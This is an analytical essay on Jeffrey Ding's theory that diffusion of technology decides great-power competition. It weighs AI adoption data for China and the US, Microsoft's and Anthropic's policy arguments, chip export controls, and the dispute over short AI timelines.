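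This would strongly support Ding if the Chinese figure were right, but that figure is hard to believe. Microsoft, which has promoted Ding's book, bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The adjustment works only if people who use Microsoft's products are a good guide to people who don't. They may well not be in China, where so many people use AI through Chinese phone apps that Microsoft has little data on. The report doesn't discuss this problem.

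China's official count is far higher. The state-run China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft's estimate for the first half of that year was 15.4% of working-age people, or roughly 150 million. The official count had also doubled in six months, so the near-halt in growth that Microsoft's data suggest by early 2026 is unlikely.

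China's 36.5% and the American 31.3% don't show that China is ahead, because the first figure comes from a survey and the second from software records. A survey could easily produce a higher American figure too. In the roundtable, Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, had asked whose measurements decide that a technology has spread successfully. Here, the choice of measurement changes the estimate of China's adoption by a factor of more than three.

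Both numbers also don't measure much of what the theory is about. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay counts as a user, while a factory that has reorganised its production around AI is counted only through any workers who use a chatbot. The United Arab Emirates tops Microsoft's table at 70.1%, but few people expect it to become the leading economic power. Testing Ding's claim properly would require comparable figures on how firms in many industries use AI and whether it makes them more productive.

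### The case that China is catching up

China's adoption of technology looks strongest in its factories. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese companies installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total. It estimates that China installed about ten times as many as the United States in 2025.

These totals are less impressive relative to the size of China's workforce. IFR had previously put China well ahead of the United States in robots per worker, which contradicted Ding's claim that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt them. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael argued that the calculation left out many Chinese factory workers, and put the true figure at 167 robots per 10,000 factory workers. In April 2026 IFR revised its estimate to 166, using updated Chinese labour statistics. The United States has 307, so on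 this measure Ding was right about the level of adoption.

Ding may not be right for long. China's figure grew by 17% in a year and North America's by 4%. If China kept up that pace and the United States grew at the North American rate, China would catch up in about five years. Even then, robots are only a rough guide to the use of AI, and they show almost nothing about its use in offices, shops and hospitals. Japan was also very good at manufacturing, but in Ding's account it fell short because computers did too little for the rest of its economy.

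The Chinese government has also made diffusion an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan, which calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 in fields including science, industry, consumer services and government. But the plan leaves room for argument over what counts as adoption. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the target without much change in how its companies work. Local officials, who set targets for the AI industry above the national one after 2017, have good reason to count generously.

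Kang argued more broadly that China could succeed where Japan had failed. With four times the population of the United States, China can match the size of the American economy with a quarter of its income per person. Kang also cited a figure from Ding's own book, that rising productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. If so, China had not grown mainly by adding workers and machines, and it might have more room to keep catching up than its critics assume.

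Ding answered that economic size isn't enough, because a large population is expensive to support and police. He looks at size and efficiency together. He wrote that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. China's total output is now around 65% of the American level, and it is further behind on efficiency, so it is further from catching up than Japan was at its peak.

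Ding's two figures for Japan can't use the same measure, however. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85% of American income per person, its total output would have been a little over 40% of America's. The 85% must be adjusted for price differences between the countries, while the 71% for total output uses market exchange rates.

A simple measure of size and efficiency combined, similar to one Ding cites with approval, multiplies a country's total output by its income per person, both as fractions of the American level. At market exchange rates, Japan at its peak scores about 1 and China today about 0.1. After adjusting for price differences between countries, both score about 0.4, because China's economy is then roughly 30% larger than America's. Whether China has already matched Japan's challenge therefore depends on which prices are used. By either method, China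 is far behind where Japan was on income per person, which is closer to what Ding's theory tries to explain.

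## How the diffusion argument entered policy debates and met short timelines

The best-documented way Ding's theory reached policy circles is through Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. When Smith interviewed Ding on his podcast, *Tools and Weapons*, he said that his son, who works for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had brought a copy of Ding's book to Seattle. Smith asked if he could have it and "absolutely devoured it". Microsoft later bought 600 copies. Smith gave one to Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, and others to colleagues. He told Ding he thought it was the most important technology book of 2024.

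### From the book to the Senate

In January 2025 Smith published *The golden opportunity for American AI*, which offered advice to the incoming Trump administration. He covered the same three industrial revolutions as Ding and explained each in much the same way.

| Period | Ding's explanation | Smith's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, from the 1700s | Iron machinery, with mechanics' institutes spreading the skills | Ironworking, with technical associations and apprenticeships |
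| United States, late 1800s | Machine tools, with land-grant colleges training mechanical engineers | Electricity and machine tools, with land-grant colleges training mechanical engineers |
| United States, late 1900s | Computers, with universities teaching software engineering | Chips and software, with new computer science departments |

Many people compare AI to electricity, but few explain America's rise by machine tools and land-grant colleges, which states founded with the help of federal land. Smith even used the phrase "skilling infrastructure", close to Ding's "skill infrastructure". The overlap is too specific to be a coincidence, although Smith didn't say on the podcast when he had read the book.

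In May 2025 Smith repeated the argument to the Senate Commerce Committee. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, he said that the countries that gain most from a technology are those that adopt it fastest and most widely, not necessarily those that invent it. He said the United States "must win the AI diffusion race", mainly by teaching Americans to use AI. Neither the post nor the testimony names Ding.

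Smith also changed the diffusion argument, putting an "innovation race" first and treating adoption as a second race alongside it. Ding told him on the podcast that policymakers often ask why they can't do both. Ding's answer was that they have limited money, talent and political capital, and that the two aims sometimes conflict. For instance, China wants its companies to use Chinese technology, which slows adoption because they can't simply choose the best supplier.

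Smith's third priority, exporting American AI before Chinese AI takes hold abroad, comes more from Microsoft's reading of recent history than from Ding. Smith pointed to Huawei, whose subsidised equipment came to dominate many countries' telephone networks. Ding's theory is about adoption at home, and it implies that who supplies the technology matters fairly little.

Microsoft has an obvious commercial interest in Smith's advice. It sells AI software and rents out the computing power to run it, so it gains customers when more people learn to use AI or when government agencies adopt it, as Smith also urged. He was fairly open about the connection. He told Ding that when he entered the software industry in Europe in the early 1990s, the strategy was to enforce copyright so that companies had to pay for software, and to train people to use it.

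Training users was therefore good business for Microsoft some thirty years before Ding's book came out. The book gave Smith a better argument for it, based on three centuries of history, but that doesn't show that Ding changed what Microsoft did. Microsoft featured the book in its Book Talk series in March 2025. In November, it announced in *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) separate indices of who builds the best models, who has the infrastructure and who uses AI.

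### The AI Diffusion Rule

Smith's testimony also dealt with the "AI Diffusion Rule", an export control that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. "Diffusion" here meant the spread of advanced American AI chips to other countries, which the government wanted to limit and supervise. The rule did not concern how widely Americans used AI.

The rule put many friendly countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel, in a second tier and capped the number of advanced chips that companies could send there. It also set security standards for data centres, partly to stop people diverting chips to China. In February 2025, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Smith asked the new government to keep the standards but drop the caps, because he thought the caps would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft stood to gain directly from dropping the caps,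 since it had data centres in many of the second-tier countries and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland.

On 8 May, the day Smith testified, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks posted that the rule "must go". The administration withdrew it that month. A few days later, Sacks complained that the rule had "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world" (CNAS, *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that replacing it with country-by-country deals would require thousands of licensing decisions that officials lacked the capacity to handle. Ding's theory doesn't settle that dispute, because a country could be good or bad at using AI at home whether its export rules were tight or loose.

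### Who credits Ding and who shares the word

The word "diffusion" has become so common in Washington that using it is poor evidence that someone has read Ding. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, wrote with Tal Feldman in January 2026 that the contest with China was more about diffusion, but they meant "embedding American systems abroad before rivals can spread their own". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is closer to Ding's argument because it calls for faster adoption at home as well as exports. However, it doesn't mention him, and a government can want its companies to use a new technology without having a theory of great powers.

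Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the *New York Times* in May 2026 that "China is running a different kind of race", which Chan called diffusion. Chan described delivery robots, robot waiters and self-driving cars in Chinese cities, but acknowledged that some of this was not yet widespread. Chan doesn't credit Ding in the published extracts, and emphasizes how hard China is working at diffusion, whereas Ding's best-known finding is that China is bad at it.

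Some writers do credit Ding. *Beyond the Frontier*, a policy essay from NYU DRI, credits him for its claim that long-term diffusion decides economic competition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite him in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, on how much countries differ in their ability to spread innovations. They use the point in a broader argument that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Ding's book also drew the attention of the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), though this doesn't show that it affected policy.

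A writer can also cite Ding without taking much from him. In *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, Culbreth (2026) cites Ding's 2024 article for a definition of diffusion, then argues that the United States is "not doing nearly as well" as China at using AI to improve daily life. The article's main finding, however, is that China has a diffusion deficit. Culbreth cites Microsoft's estimate of how many Americans use AI but leaves out its much lower, though doubtful, estimate for China.

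### The case for acting before 2028

Smith, Chan and Culbreth can all argue for wider adoption without saying when AI will transform the world, but many people in AI governance think the date is crucial. They have "short timelines", meaning they expect AI that can transform economies and militaries to arrive within a few years. In May 2026, Anthropic published *2028*, which builds a detailed policy case on that view.

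Anthropic expects such systems by 2028. It argues that AI will increasingly help build better AI, so a country with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and pull further ahead. The United States has far more computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

On this account, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones partly through talent and partly by evading American restrictions. They smuggle chips, use banned chips in data centres outside China, and rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic thinks that if Washington stopped these practices, the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months.

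A lead of that length can matter because some dangerous uses of AI require only a few people and so don't take decades to spread. Anthropic gives the example of its own model Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure without first training a large workforce. Anthropic also says that a government can field new military AI capabilities "in weeks, not years".

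Anthropic also expects a large lead to make AI safer, because laboratories in a close race have a reason to skip safety tests. It lists domestic adoption as one of four fronts in the competition and accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and more effectively, but it ranks model quality first. Like Microsoft, Anthropic would profit from its own advice, since Chinese laboratories compete with it for customers.

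### Ding's objections

Ding replied about two weeks later in issue #360 of his newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding, who attends church regularly but no longer considers himself an evangelical, compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and questioned seven of its assumptions.

Ding began with the date. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the company was writing about 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. It's a good joke but a weak argument. Anthropic expects the systems to have arrived by 2028, so its forecast has slipped by two years at most and perhaps not at all. Bad forecasts from 2017 are also weak evidence about systems that people can now test.

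Ding's more important objection is that even if the systems arrive on time, their effects will come later. In his book he found that more than ten general-purpose technologies had spread slowly. For armed forces, he relies on *Engines of Power*, a 2023 study of electricity that he wrote with Allan Dafoe and cited to the Senate Intelligence Committee that year. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. Ding expects something similar from AI and thinks its use in drones is overhyped.

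Anthropic took "weeks" from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing military technology has become that short. The war shows that armed forces at war can adopt some new equipment very quickly, but not that a large peacetime military could reorganise its logistics or command at the same speed.

AI may still spread through armies faster than electricity did, because armies had to acquire generators and cables but can often reach a new AI model over networks they already have. Smith drew a similar distinction for civilians in CSIS's *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). Electricity and the telephone, which needed a new physical grid, took half a century or more to reach 80% of the American public, while radio and the internet took 15 to 20 years. Smith puts AI in the faster group but doubts that everyday use will reach 80%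 in under ten years, a timetable still far longer than Anthropic's.

Ding conceded more on cyberattacks. He saw "some validity" in the worry about Mythos, because Chinese regulations might require companies to tell the government about software flaws they find. But he said the regulations are unclear about who has to report what, and he wasn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Both are reasons to doubt how serious the danger is, but neither depends on slow diffusion, which offers little protection against a threat that a small team can carry out.

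He also questioned whether a big American lead would make AI safer. He cited a paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who modelled an AI race in which each team knows only its own capability. They found that adding teams increases the danger when capability matters little for winning and reduces it when capability matters a lot. A theoretical model can't predict how real laboratories will behave, but this one shows that anyone who claims a bigger lead is safer needs to argue for it.

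### What chip controls cost

The disagreement about dates matters most clearly for export controls. Ding worries that they give China more reason to develop its own advanced chips, and that companies will rearrange their supply chains so that future controls don't work. He also thinks tighter controls would make cooperation on AI safety harder, including schemes that might use the chips themselves to check whether countries are keeping an agreement. If AI has little effect on national power for at least ten years, these problems have time to grow while the benefit of slowing China today fades.

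Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips well before the controls and still can't make enough good ones. The Huawei estimate strongly supports this for the next couple of years but provides very little evidence about 2036, the period Ding has in mind.

Suppose the controls gave the United States a two-year lead now and China a self-sufficient chip industry in ten years. That would be a good trade if the decisive systems arrived in 2028 and a bad one if their effects began in 2036. Ding and Anthropic could therefore agree on every fact about the chip industry and still recommend opposite policies. The timetable matters much less for Ding's domestic proposals, such as AI courses at community colleges, which are fairly cheap and would be useful either way.

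### If AI speeds up its own adoption

Past technologies couldn't improve themselves or train people to use them, but AI may be able to do both. One reader commented under issue #360 that Ding's book had shaped their view of how AI spreads, but that the post, apart from one sentence, dismissed the possibility that AI could improve AI. The objection adds force to Wei and Solingen's question of whether AI could drive its own spread. If AI systems can do the work of the engineers Ding's theory depends on, a country with enough computing power could run millions of these systems at once.

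Ding had acknowledged that AI might differ from past technologies if it sped up its own development and spread, but he expected organisations to need time to adjust. He pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a software product. The engineers had to change how they worked. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output, and their main job became designing the AI's working environment, specifying what it should do and building ways to check its output. Ding asked readers to imagine making such changes across a whole economy or army.

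His example supports both sides. The engineers did have to reorganise, but the Friday clean-ups lasted only "for a time", and three people who had figured out the method could describe it to everyone else. Better models would also leave less to clean up. The experiment is better evidence about software companies, which can change their habits quickly, than about a hospital or a navy.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer more generally that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, in laws, institutions and people's habits, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. Their argument is a good reason to expect delay wherever a regulator or a large organisation has to agree. It is weaker where a new company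 can do without the old organisation, or where a government thinks its survival is at stake.

### The evidence so far

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, "signals the arrival of an acceleration period" in AI development. It expects progress to keep coming from scaling laws, by which models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and from the growing use of AI to build new models. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already said they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so faster progress wouldn't contradict them.

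AI tools also reached more than 1.2 billion users in under three years, a faster start than the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone had, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Like Microsoft's national estimates, though, this count covers individual use rather than changes in how companies work.

Productivity figures can't settle the dispute yet. Small gains in 2026 would fit Ding's theory well, but they would be weak evidence against Anthropic's position, because Anthropic never claimed that transformative AI had already arrived. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the related point against Narayanan and Kapoor that a technology's effects can be gradual at first without following the path of earlier technologies.

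Computer security has moved much faster than the rest of the economy. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. One organisation with skilled staff and an entirely digital task got a large benefit from a new model within weeks. Attackers with the same skills could presumably do so too, even if diffusion across the whole economy takes decades, as Ding argues.
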